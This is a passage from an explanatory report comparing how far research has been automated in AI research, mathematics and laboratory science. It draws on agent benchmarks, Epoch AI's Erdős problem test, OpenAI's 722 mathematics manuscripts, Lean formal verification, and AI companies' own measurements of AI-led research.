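In the two clear successes, agents made many attempts and had to meet a fairly low standard. They also had larger budgets and newer models than the agents in *ResearchGym*. The contrast with *MLS-Bench* is more informative, because both it and the weak-to-strong experiment used Claude Opus 4.6. The model far outperformed two researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment, where it had hundreds of hours and could have its attempts scored without limit, but it usually did worse than the best existing methods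 on *MLS-Bench*, where it had three test runs per task.

This looks like poor data efficiency, since the agents did worse when they had few results to learn from. But the human methods in *MLS-Bench* were selected through years of experiments by many people, and nobody has shown that a person could invent a better one with three test runs. Lyu and colleagues found that the gains from more attempts soon levelled off on easier tasks, and that on a difficult one the agents never matched the best human method. When agents could see their results in only two of three settings, a long search maintained or improved results in those two but worsened them in the third.

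A test by Epoch AI, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence about learning from experience. Models including Claude Opus 4.8 played a complicated board game 30 times and could write down what they had learned after each game, but they didn't improve. A person would normally get better over 30 games, so this does look like a failure to learn.

The shadow evaluations point to a different weakness. The agents hadn't learned what a researcher does when told that a project rests on the wrong data. They already had the criticism they needed, and more of it would probably have led to more caveats. Published papers are a poor source for learning this because people rarely write up the attempts they abandoned. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on agents' complete records, including every dead end, though the records from Kirgis and colleagues' runs would mostly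 provide examples of what not to do.

### What a better control program could fix

Some of the failures have less to do with learning, and a control program could address them by repeating the page limit before each draft, warning the agent when a job has stalled, or preventing it from finishing with most of its money unspent. Codex ran in a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped early, and it used its whole budget, though not wisely. Sharing information also seems to help. In single runs by Chen and colleagues, removing the forum where agents read one another's results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the initial literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%.

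More elaborate programs aren't reliably better, however. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that a complex search strategy did not by itself guarantee good results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) added a seventh agent to the comparison and found that the differences among the leading agents were small relative to the variation between runs. Wen and colleagues got worse results when they made their agents follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without that sequence, the agents would test an idea with a quick, small experiment before committing to it.

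After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve their control program. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same error the research agents had made, and the underlying problems remained.

Another remedy is to run many agents in different directions and keep whatever works. Wen and colleagues question whether research taste matters if it is judged only by results, since trying varied directions may work just as well. This is plausible when every direction can be scored. The personality agent planned three directions but had no score to compare them by, and it kept the first one that seemed to work.

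## How far research has been automated in different fields

In mathematics, a computer can often check whether research has succeeded. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a small trusted program check every step of the argument. A proof that passes is correct even if it looks strange, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In AI research, some results can be scored but others need an expert's opinion, and experiments take minutes to weeks. Laboratory experiments take days to months and also use up materials. If fields are automated faster when their results are easier to check, AI should have progressed most in mathematics and least in laboratory research.

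### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say little about the ones they fail to solve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI admitted failing on other major problems but didn't disclose how many or what the failures cost. The article suggests choosing a set of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

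Epoch AI has built a set of unsolved problems from the many hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 652 of his problems were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked the 68 he considered most significant and difficult. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

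Five models each attempted all 68 problems once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had no internet access and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the control program, which brought the total number of problems solved to five.

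| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three extra solutions each cost more than $300, so the budget limit alone would have kept them out of the official score. More money and more attempts didn't help with the other problems, which Astra failed to solve in 172 attempts. Failed attempts could be identified without anyone reading them. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and the successful ones accounted for less than $6,000 of the total.

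The test probably understates how often Astra can find a proof, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it in words. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The proof relied on a deep result that Lean's standard library didn't contain, so the Lean version had to include a full proof of that result.

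By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each containing a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

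OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9% of them. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that computation very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much computation as the successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times higher. OpenAI hasn't published the list of failures, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

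News reports give different figures for how much of the work has a formal proof because they don't all count the same thing. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the figure for the manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives it for problems.

| Unit counted | Total | With a formal proof | Without one |
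|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 719 | 300 (42%) | 419 (58%) |
| Problems | 372 | 127 (34%) | 245 (66%) |

OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements and citations. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

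Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results OpenAI published to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about proofs that have not been formally checked.

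People will need a long time to check those manuscripts by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Some of the manuscripts also rely on one another. The model claims to have shown that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, that proof depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody has confirmed. An error in either could invalidate the larger result, much as the sign error did.

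### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Epoch AI dealt with this by setting the formal statements in advance. It took most of them from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind, and Bloom reviewed the ones Epoch AI had produced with AI. By contrast, four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

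Some formal statements are easy to compare with the results they represent. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the formal check.

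In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions, and published a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, considers it apparently solved but wants mathematicians to check the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

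Outsiders can only check what a company publishes. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI released the argument and a Lean proof. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the experts examining it include two of the people who formulated the hypothesis, and they stress that their involvement doesn't certify the result. The same day, OpenAI claimed a major result about the mathematics behind particle physics, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists study it.

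Models are getting much better at writing formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in May to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that it had worked. By November, according to Anthropic, the same job took 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, formalised a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages and found 96 small, correctable errors in 47 published papers. If this progress continues, computers may check most of OpenAI's remaining manuscripts before people read them.

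Faster checking still won't show whether a problem was worth solving. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of its own problems, because a few were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do part of what researchers call judgement, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many poor problems it also proposed. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that using open problems to test models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

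### AI companies measuring themselves

Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean check of a mathematical proof. But the most direct evidence that AI research is being automated comes from the companies automating it, and outsiders mostly can't verify it.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic's own models rated Claude's contributions, so the estimate would be too high if they tended to overrate them.

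The index measures the share of the work that Claude leads, not its speed. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but that estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where AI should help most.

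OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern also rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. In those cases, the person had to notice that the agent was going wrong and know how to correct it, which is a large part of research judgement. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents failed even with help.

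In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat. This is one person's interpretation of a company's data, but it fits the finding by Kirgis and colleagues that agents can run hundreds of experiments and still produce a paper that experts reject.

### When each data point takes days

According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

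If the group is right, much of the evidence came from years of human laboratory work. Claude may still have made an important contribution, for example by finding a pattern the researchers had missed. But the case would then show that a model can help interpret data people have already gathered, and we could learn little from it about how many experiments a model would need to make a discovery from scratch.

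The number of attempts a learner needs matters much more in a laboratory than in mathematics. Suppose a robotic laboratory runs 50 experiments at a time and each batch takes a week. A learner that needs 1,000 experiments will take 20 weeks, while one that needs only 100 will take two. In mathematics, a model that was ten times as efficient might solve a problem in 18 minutes instead of three hours. That would save money, but few mathematicians would mind waiting the three hours.

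A bigger laboratory helps only if the experiments don't depend on one another. In the drug-discovery project that Yang, Yin and Wu describe, each of the five rounds depended on the results of the one before, so extra robots couldn't have run the rounds in parallel. A learner that gets more out of each round could finish in fewer rounds, so low data efficiency may hold back laboratory science even if models become good at planning experiments.

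### Whether ease of checking explains the ranking

So far, automation has gone furthest in mathematics, followed by AI research and then laboratory science, as expected. There is very little evidence for ranking laboratory science last, since a single disputed discovery can't show how far automation has progressed in such a large field. The three fields also differ in ways other than how easily results can be checked.

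Mathematics has unusually good training data. A published proof contains most of the reasoning a reader needs, and Epoch AI could give its agents 476,000 papers in pure mathematics to consult. A laboratory paper describes a procedure but usually leaves out the failed attempts and the practical skill needed to make it work. This difference could make mathematics easier to automate than laboratory science, even if results in both were equally easy to check.

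Companies have also invested heavily in mathematics, partly for publicity. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions including Navier–Stokes, after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. But investment is a poor explanation for the gap between mathematics and AI research, because the companies have an even stronger reason to automate their own work and are trying hard to do so.

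About two-thirds of the problems in OpenAI's release had no formal proof when the company published them, and it is adding more Lean proofs as it obtains them. The model could evidently write up a solution without first verifying it in Lean, so formal checking may not be what matters. Automatic checks may still have helped OpenAI train the model, but its announcement doesn't describe the training.

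Comparisons within AI research avoid some of these difficulties. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve, and the agents succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such score and failed. Both teams used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's training data and the money spent on it cannot explain the difference. However, Chen and colleagues' agents also had an easier standard to beat.

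A reliable way to check results doesn't seem to be enough when a model can use it only a few times, as on *MLS-Bench*. In mathematics, results can be checked reliably and each attempt takes few resources, so a company can let a model fail on more than 3,600 problems and publish its solutions to the rest. A model that learned as slowly in a laboratory would run out of time and materials long before it had failed that many times.
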